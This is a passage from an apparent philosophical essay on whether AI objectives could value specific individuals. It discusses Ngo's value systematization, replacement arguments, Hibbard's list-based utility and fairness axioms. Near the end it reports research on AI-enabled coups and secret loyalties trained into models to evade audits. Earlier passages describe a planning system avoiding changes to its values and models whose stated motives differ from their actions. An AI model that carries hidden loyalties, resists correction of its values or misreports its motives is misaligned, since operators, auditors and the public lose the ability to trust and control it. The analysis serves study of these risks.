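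P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose "Alice is cured" has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and "Carol is cured" has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference in means is 1, the square root is also 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose Alice's cure about 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, which Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign that coherent values emerge with scale. Some of the values were unpleasant. Models valued lives differently depending on the country, and the utilities also ranked the wellbeing of particular named people and of AI systems.

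But a forced choice makes a model pick one person even if it regards both as equal, so a slight tendency to pick the first option or the more familiar name can look like a preference. Asking each question in both orders helps with the bias toward the first option but not the bias toward familiar names. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the values models seem to express in surveys are highly unstable across question formats. If a preference for Alice disappears when the questioner adds "no preference" to the options, it was at most a weak attachment.

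Even a stable preference about a famous person wouldn't show that the model values or dislikes *him*. The model associates his name with what it learned about him in training. A model that ranks a politician low may be responding to his policies, and might rank a fictional politician with the same record just as low.

Another approach is to look inside the model. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes a unit in CLIP, a system trained to match images with captions, that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". The unit responds to him across very different kinds of picture, as a representation of an individual would, but it also responds to spiders. A unit like this responds to whatever goes together with a character in the data, and we can't tell from its activity which of those things identify him. Representing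 someone is also different from valuing him, since a system may use the representation only to make predictions.

### A test with two women

A better experiment would use people the model couldn't have read about. Engineers could invent Alice and Beth, give them the same traits, and train a model with corrections that favour Alice, who holds the account. To control for any preference for the name "Alice" from earlier training, they would train a second model to favour Beth. They would then tell each model that something had changed and put it in situations where it could help only one of the women.

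| What the model learns | Goal follows the name | Goal follows the traits | Goal follows the account | Goal follows Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Beth have swapped names | Helps Beth | Helps either | Helps Alice | Helps Alice |
| Alice has lost the traits after a stroke | Helps Alice | Helps Beth | Helps Alice | Helps Alice |
| Beth has taken over the account | Helps Alice | Helps either | Helps Beth | Helps Alice |
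| A copy has Alice's name and account, and Alice is elsewhere | Helps the copy | Helps either | Helps the copy | Helps Alice |

In the last row, the model chooses between Alice and her copy, and the table assumes that only the original counts as Alice. The model should be able to decline to choose. If it does choose, it should have to act on the choice, for example by giving one of the women its only delivery slot, because a model may describe its priorities differently from how it acts.

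A model that helped Alice in all four cases would have shown much more than a preference for a name. It could still be following a description of her past, such as "the woman in the training episodes", and, as with the household system, no record of behaviour can rule out every such description. But the test would rule out the descriptions that an engineer is most likely to confuse with Alice.

### From Alice to everyone

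Even if training produces a system that values Alice, the system may stop valuing her once it starts to organise its values. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo (2023) describes how an agent can come to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to physics, where Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of relativity. His clearest example in ethics is utilitarians, who begin with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring primarily about welfare, which covers many of those intuitions.

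In the same way, care for Alice, Bob and Carol could become care for people in general. The system's behavior would hardly change at first, because Alice is a person too and it would still order her medicine. But it would accept an exchange that it previously rejected. In the swap test, the score would no longer change when Alice and Beth traded places.

Ngo thinks how far this goes depends on two pressures, simplicity and what he calls conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values and goals. He doesn't give a formula, but a toy version shows how they interact. Suppose a set of values gets one penalty point for each bit needed to write it down and two for each past decision it would have reversed, and the system moves to the set with the lowest total.

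Suppose the system works in a care home with twenty residents and has learned to care about each of them separately, and about Alice most of all. A value scores one point for each bit needed to state it and two for each past decision it would have reversed, and lower scores are better. Picking out one resident takes about 5 bits, so the full list scores about 100. "Everyone in this home" takes 10 bits. If the system has put Alice ahead of somebody else on thirty occasions, this general value would have reversed all thirty decisions, so it scores 10 + 2 × 30 = 70, which is still better than the list. "Everyone in this home, and Alice first" takes only 15 bits and reverses no decisions, so it has the best score of the three, 15.

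In this example, care for Alice survives as an exception to a general rule, but only because the system has acted on it often enough. If Alice's interests had conflicted with someone else's just twice, the general value would have had a penalty of 14, and the system would have dropped the exception. The system drops the nineteen other attachments because nothing it ever did distinguished them from a general concern for residents.

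Simplifying a system's values is less likely to remove its attachment to a person if she is the only one it cares about. If a system values Alice and nobody else, it has no list of people to compress, and "everyone" isn't a simpler goal than "Alice" when the system already has a concept of her. Ngo points out that we should judge the simplicity of a value by the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. He says it would be odd to value doing what God wants if you don't believe in any gods.

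He also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. A system that wants resources in general, but trains only where money is the only resource, might end up wanting just money. One of his human examples is someone who starts by caring about friendships in general and gradually comes to care mainly about particular friends. Many people come to love each other this way, and roughly the same thing happens to the gosling.

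But concretization can also work against Alice. Ngo expects that once a system has merged all its values but one into a single broad value, the remaining one will look disproportionately complex, and discarding it would simplify the system a lot. In the care home, picking out Alice originally took 5 of 100 bits, but it takes 5 of 15 after the other attachments have merged.

### The agent that loves Alice and Bob

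In the discussion of Ngo's post, a critic argues that an agent can adopt broader goals without giving up its narrow ones. He imagines an agent that loves two people, Alice and Bob, and has a perfect model of the world from the start. If it takes up world politics, it will work for a stronger economy because that is good for Alice and Bob. It might even promote the welfare of all humans, but only as a means, and its love for the two of them would not change.

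We could tell an agent that loves Alice and Bob from a utilitarian only when their goals conflicted. Suppose one policy gives Alice, Bob and a million strangers one unit of welfare each. A second gives Alice and Bob two units each and takes one unit from every stranger. The agent counts only Alice's and Bob's welfare, so it scores the policies 2 and 4 and picks the second, whereas a utilitarian would pick the first. If the agent never faces a choice like that, its behaviour will look impartial. So broad benevolence in a system isn't evidence that it has lost its attachments to individuals.

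Ngo agrees with the critic about this agent, but they disagree about why people's broader goals so often stop being mere means. The critic thinks that someone who spends her days thinking about whole populations gets used to valuing their welfare and forgets that she first wanted it for her friends' sake. A well-designed agent would never forget this. Ngo thinks the broader values prevail mainly because the narrow ones are badly defined. Nobody has a perfect model of the world, so everybody eventually meets cases that their old values don't cover, and a more general value often does.

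Suppose an agent wants a particular gear to keep turning, and the gear happens to drive a piston. Ngo thinks the agent might come to value whichever gear drives the piston, and so not mind if someone swapped the original for a copy. This change in what the agent values would be especially tempting if the gear kept repairing itself with new atoms until there was no clear line between it and another gear, while "the gear that drives the piston" stayed clear.

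The critic replies that the agent hasn't changed its values here. It couldn't inspect them directly, and when somebody first asked about a swap, it found out that it had cared about the gear's function all along. He compares this with a different sort of correction, in which you want to pay a friend throughout, but realise you have the wrong account number just before sending the money, and use the right one.

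People are in the same position when a philosopher first asks them about duplicates. If Tom thinks about Beth and decides that she would do just as well as Alice, it is hard to say whether he has stopped loving Alice in particular or has learned that he never did. The distinction is easier to draw for a machine with a readable objective, because engineers could run the swap test before and after the system considered the question. A change in the result would mean that the objective itself had changed.

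Ngo's explanation is strongest where Alice's identity is unclear. If a scanner makes two copies of her, the rules for tracking a person conflict, so a system that values her has to decide how to treat the copies, while a system that values people in general can count both. But such cases are rare at present, and a system could settle them by adopting a rule about copies, without having to stop valuing Alice in ordinary cases.

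### What protects an attachment

A system that plans ahead has a reason to keep its current values. Suppose it expects Alice's welfare to be 9 if it keeps valuing her, and 6 if it comes to value everyone equally. Its present objective scores Alice's welfare, so it prefers the first future and will avoid the change if it can, whether or not its attachment is reasonable. But to avoid the change, it must know the change is coming and have some control over it, and training can alter a network's values without giving it that knowledge or control.

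Ngo suggests some features of training that might slow the change anyway. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, makes small adjustments, so a network's representation of what it values will tend to shift gradually. Values in earlier layers may be harder to alter than those in later ones. Developers may also choose to build stable systems. However, training already favours simple solutions, and developers often strengthen that tendency because it helps a system apply what it has learned to new tasks. Ngo expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people, because they will have less need to limit their use of space and data than human brains do.

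The critic doubts that a preference for simplicity is usually strong enough to overpower love. He notes that the simplest values would be no values, which hardly anyone finds tempting. People sometimes leave a difficult partner for someone easier to get along with, but he doesn't think most changes in our values are like that. Ngo himself says that the drive to systematize is strong in morality and weak elsewhere, and that we rarely feel we need to systematize our tastes in food. Most people seem to treat friendship more like taste in food than like morality, and feel no pressure to like everyone equally.

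A lot therefore depends on whether the system asks why it cares about Alice, and what answer it will accept. Ngo imagines a training scheme that rewards AIs for accurately describing their intentions before they act, and thinks they might come to favour intentions that are quick to describe and justify. "Because she is Alice" is quick to say, but if the raters want a reason that would apply to anyone, the system will do better with "because she is a person in need", and training may gradually make that its real motive. Raters might reject the first answer even if, as the parity argument holds, valuing Alice for no further reason is no worse than valuing happiness for no further reason.

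Not all humans demand such reasons. In *The Righteous Mind*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt recalls telling people stories about disgusting but harmless acts, such as a family eating its dead dog, and asking those who disapproved to explain why. Students at the University of Pennsylvania readily gave justifications, but working-class adults he interviewed outside a nearby McDonald's often stared at him as if it were strange to ask. A learned system may therefore look for a principle behind each of its attachments, or accept them without one, depending on which kind of people it learned from.

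Even an agent that looks for a principle may change what it professes more than what it pursues. Another participant in the discussion doubts that many self-described hardcore utilitarians have systematic values. He suspects that the part of them that talks conflicts with other parts and sometimes suppresses them. If an AI's professed values can likewise differ from the ones it acts on, we couldn't tell from its explanation of why it helps Alice whether it would accept Beth.

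## Whether such objectives would be safe and fair

Whether a system would accept Beth in Alice's place matters much more if the system can make the exchange itself. Suppose a very capable system runs an island where ten people live, each of whom would have a welfare of 6 over the rest of her life. It could painlessly kill all ten, giving each a welfare of 0 instead, and create ten others with a welfare of 9 each.

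| Objective | Keep the ten | Replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 60 | 90 |
| Average welfare | 6 | 9 |
| Total welfare of the ten people now on the island | 60 | 0 |

A system with either of the first two objectives makes the exchange. A system with the last objective refuses, and would still refuse if each newcomer had a welfare of 900.

Philosophers call this the replacement argument and mostly use it against utilitarians. Knutsson (2017) quotes Dale Jamieson's 1984 version, in which a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people take their place. In Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth case, the replacements could be brains in vats or sentient machines, and their total wellbeing need only be slightly higher than that of the people they replace. Knutsson is defending negative utilitarianism, which aims only to minimise suffering, against the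 charge that it would approve of destroying the world. He thinks ordinary utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable, but he isn't arguing that anyone is irreplaceable. Still, the argument applies to any objective that adds up a property without regard to who has it.

Utilitarians often reply that killing is hardly ever the best option in real life, or that people do better by following rules against killing than by calculating each time. These are good replies about human killers, who misjudge the consequences and leave grieving families behind. They are weaker for a system that predicts well and could replace everyone at once, leaving nobody to grieve.

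### A mother who values every child

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness and to value it. But in the slides for his talk *What is This Thing Called Love?*, he rejected using a single value for average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by killing unhappy people. He wanted the machine to be "like a mother who values every child".

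Suppose nine people rate their lives at 0.8 and a tenth rates hers at 0.1. The average is 0.73. If the tenth dies and drops out of the calculation, it rises to 0.8. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, suggested that the machine should go on counting people after they die, at the maximum level of unhappiness. He later turned the idea into a formula, which Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives in its simplest form as

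U = (1/|D|) Σ u_d

where D is a list of people, |D| is the number of people on it, and u_d is person d's rating of a possible future, from 0 to 1. The dead stay on the list at 0, so the tenth person's death would now lower the average to 0.72.

This is still an average, so people's protection comes from the list of who is included. The designers can explicitly list the humans alive when they create the system. Hibbard excludes anyone who comes into existence later so that the system has no motive to create people who are easier to please. On the island, ten newcomers who gave everything a 1 would add nothing to the score.

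A list also helps with an objection to Hibbard's earliest proposal, from 2001, in which machines would learn "unconditional love for all humans" from smiling faces and happy voices. Yudkowsky argues in *Magical Categories* that such a machine might tile the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would be better than we are at recognising real humans. That doesn't help if the machine can tell a doll from a human but has learned to value what they have in common, such as smiles, whereas a list would exclude the doll.

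Naming particular people in a machine's objective protects them from being exchanged for others, but not from being altered. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to edit them, much as people who love nature might edit out its worst parasites. If the system slowly rewired Alice until she was delighted with everything, she would still be Alice under each of the usual rules for tracking a person.

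Hibbard's system predicts how Alice, as she is now, would rate a future after exploring it in a simulation. She would probably give a low score to a future in which someone had operated on her brain to make her content, which would discourage the system from bringing that future about. So the system has to specify what to promote as well as whom it concerns.

If an objective always scores death as 0 and never scores a life lower, the system will keep a dying man alive however much pain he is in. But in Anderson's example, the best expression of love may be to wish him a quick death.

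### Cohen on keeping what we have

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias toward keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He says we can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. These two ways of valuing correspond roughly to the particularist view and the relationship view, though Cohen applies them to statues and colleges as well as people. The bias isn't absolute (*Finding Oneself in the Other*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), so a large enough gain could still outweigh it.

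Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes and criticises the argument that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one has treated the old statue as a mere vessel for beauty. Korsgaard similarly complains that utilitarians treat people as places where valuable things happen.

Nebel agrees that we should care about valuable things and not just about the value in them, but he doubts that this rules out replacing them. Someone could exchange one of Princess Diana's dresses, or one of Hendrix's guitars, for another without having regarded the first as a mere means. Nobody has a reason to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available, even though pleasure is good for its own sake.

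He proposes that we have reason to preserve something worth caring about when, and because, preserving it is good *for it*. This fits the island case well, because each of the ten would lose the rest of her life, while the newcomers would lose nothing if the system never created them. Many philosophers accept that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. So the extra 30 units of welfare don't compensate anybody.

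I think this explains what is wrong with the exchange better than Cohen's account does. But like Kant's idea of dignity, it protects Alice and Beth equally, so it gives the particularist no reason to favour Alice.

### Repairs that name no one

A property theorist might therefore try to protect the ten islanders without a list, by subtracting a penalty k for every death. Everyone dies eventually, so the exchange adds ten deaths to the total. It also adds 30 units of welfare, so the system refuses if k is more than 3. But if the newcomers would have a welfare of 50 each, the gain is 440 and k has to be more than 44, and for any fixed k the system would accept the exchange if the newcomers' welfare were high enough.

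A high penalty also discourages births. With k at 45, a child who would have a lifetime welfare of 40 lowers the score by 5, so the system prefers that her parents don't have her. The engineers could count only the deaths the system causes, but then it might let the ten die of something treatable.

Another repair is to count people's preferences. Suppose each islander wants to go on living, and satisfying this wish is worth 5 points. Keeping the ten now scores 60 + 50 = 110. If the newcomers' wish to live counts as well, replacement scores 90 + 50 = 140, which is still higher. If only the preferences that exist at the time of the decision count, replacement scores 90 and the system keeps the ten. But it would replace them if the newcomers had a welfare of 12 each, because 120 is more than 110.

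A consequentialist can also assign value to a thing's history. Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that many of Cohen's cases can be explained by treating extrinsic properties, such as historical significance, as sources of final value. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) likewise traces our reasons for conserving a thing to its properties or the value that depends on them. The objective could give each islander a bonus for the shared past that newcomers couldn't have. Arithmetically, the bonus works like a penalty on deaths, so a large enough gain in welfare outweighs it too.

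These objectives don't refer to any particular person, so the score would stay the same if two islanders traded places completely. The objectives favour people who are already here, meaning whoever exists when the system makes its choice. A property theorist who accepts this preference can protect existing people from many replacements, but not from those that offer a large enough gain.

If he wants protection that no gain in welfare can override, he could turn to rights. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes rights as claims by individuals that resist aggregation. A right not to be killed would forbid the exchange however high the newcomers' welfare, and everyone can have such a right. But Gabriel thinks it may be difficult to guarantee that a system will respect rights if optimization guides its learning and its decisions. A list of people is much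 easier to include in an ordinary score than rights are.

### What a list leaves out

An objective that lets no gain to anyone else outweigh the interests of the people on a list protects those people, but this is also its flaw. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* uses a series of imaginary memoirs to describe humans who serve the interests of ants. In one, humans have filled Mars with laboratories and are spreading through the galaxy, all to protect the ants on Earth, whose hills nobody may alter. Conitzer is uneasy about using a universe this way, and wonders whether the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills.

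The list also leaves out people who don't exist yet. Suppose the island's system could bury its waste cheaply, which would raise the welfare of each of the ten by 0.1, but the waste would leak in 2150 and lower the welfare of a hundred people by 5 each. The listed welfare rises by 1, so the system buries the waste. If its objective counted everyone, total welfare would fall by 499 and the system would reject the plan.

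Hibbard's system might reject it too, because the ratings on his list can reflect concern for other people. If the islanders care about their descendants, they will give a low rating to a future with a leak. But the system would then count unborn people only to the extent that living people care about them.

He also considers adding people to the list over time, with the current members deciding by consensus who counts as human. The designers would have to build these revisions into the system's definition, since it might not choose them under its existing objective. The revisions would add children once they were born, but too late to affect a decision about waste made a century earlier.

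A compromise is to count the listed people's welfare five times and everyone else's once, though somebody still has to choose that multiplier. Keeping the islanders then scores 5 × 60 = 300, and replacing them scores 90. The system would replace them only if each newcomer's welfare were above 30. This gives existing people a strong but limited priority, as Cohen wanted, and gives the people of 2150 enough weight to stop the waste.

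### Trading places and fair rankings

Economists and philosophers who study social choice ask how to combine many people's interests into one ranking. One of their standard conditions is the anonymity axiom, under which the ranking shouldn't change when people trade places. The objective "Alice's welfare" violates this axiom because its score changes in the swap test.

An objective that lists everyone alive and weights them equally satisfies the axiom as long as the people who trade places are both on the list. Suppose Alice is on it with a welfare of 9, and Dora, who will be born in 2090 and isn't on it, will have a welfare of 4. If they exchange lives completely, including their dates of birth, while the list still names Alice, the score falls from 9 to 4. The objective treats the people on the list impartially but favours them over everyone else.

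I don't think every system has to satisfy the axiom. A defence lawyer works for her client rather than whoever would benefit most, and we accept this partly because other defendants have lawyers too. A rule that every household system should work for its own household is equally general, even though each system favours somebody.

Letting household systems be partial to their own users becomes less fair when some people have no such system. Suppose ten patients need an appointment and a clinic releases eight at midnight. Eight patients have systems that book immediately, and the other two call in the morning and find none left. The clinic could solve this by allocating appointments according to need. Its own system should satisfy anonymity, meaning that who a patient is makes no difference in itself, and then the household systems can reasonably remain partial.

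Gabriel thinks the main task for systems that affect everyone is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. An objective that named only a few people would be a poor candidate, since those it left out would have little reason to accept it. Hibbard says that if a very powerful system took only one person's values into account, it would make that person a dictator.

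### Loyalty that nobody else knows about

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI systems loyal to one leader could make it easier to seize power. People who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. If loyal AI systems did that work, the leader would need far fewer people to agree. The loyalty could be open, as when the head of an institution has its systems obey him personally, or somebody could build it in secretly.

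Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, focus on models that advance the interests of a particular person, company or state without the knowledge of their operators, auditors or users. They report that people can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and that these can escape audits that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. They also mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behaviour alone doesn't show that anyone intended it, and intention is part of the definition of a secret loyalty in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*.

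According to Forethought's summary, such loyalties vary in how much the model decides for itself what to do and in when they become active, from one narrow trigger to the model's own continuous judgment. An auditor can look for favouritism by swapping two people's names and positions in a set of test cases. A change in the answers that the facts don't justify is some evidence of favouritism, but the absence of a change doesn't rule it out, because the tests may have missed the trigger.

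A secret loyalty also needn't be to a person de re. One model might serve a company's founder, and another whoever runs the company. The two would behave alike until the board dismissed the founder, when the first would keep working for her against the company and the second would switch to her successor. The first is probably more dangerous to an institution that relies on being able to remove its leaders. Both are objectionable because other people rely on the model without knowing whom it serves. Alice's household system is partial too, but her neighbours know whom it serves, and it can do little more than order her medicine.

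### Users, operators and other offices

Most societies avoid personal loyalty in public life by attaching duties to offices. Hibbard describes a long shift from a social contract with separate rules for rulers and subjects to one in which everyone has the same rights, with special rights and duties for offices that people hold temporarily. AI developers have largely copied this arrangement.

Neither the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 nor the late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec makes any individual human being a terminal value. The constitution distinguishes Anthropic, operators (who build products with the model) and users (who talk to it). Someone is an operator or a user because of her part in the conversation, and one person can be both. Claude is also meant to care about people who aren't giving it instructions. The constitution does single out one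 party by name, giving Anthropic's official processes the last word on oversight, but the stated reason is that current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for the model, which is a fact about its role. The Model Spec ranks instructions in a similar way, with OpenAI's own rules above the developer's instructions and the developer's above the user's. Under the Model Spec, the model also should not pursue OpenAI's revenue as an end in itself.

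A role is a description, so duties owed to its holder pass to a new person when the holder changes. If an insurance company buys a clinic that uses a model to talk to patients, the insurer becomes the operator, and the model follows its instructions without retraining. This is usually what we want, just as we want a nurse to work with a new manager. But anyone who seizes the role also gains the model's obedience. To prevent this, Anthropic's constitution denies authority to people who steal the model or bypass Anthropic's official processes. The relevant description is therefore something like "the legitimate operator", and the model may have to judge who that is.

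Some duties to a user shouldn't transfer to the next user. Suppose Alice tells the clinic's model about an old addiction, and a year later Beth takes over her account and asks what the previous user said. A model that owes confidentiality only to its current user has no reason to refuse. A good doctor would refuse, because she owes confidentiality to former patients as well. A developer can write this duty without naming anyone, as a duty to whoever confided in the model. That rule would protect Alice's secret even after she stopped being the user.
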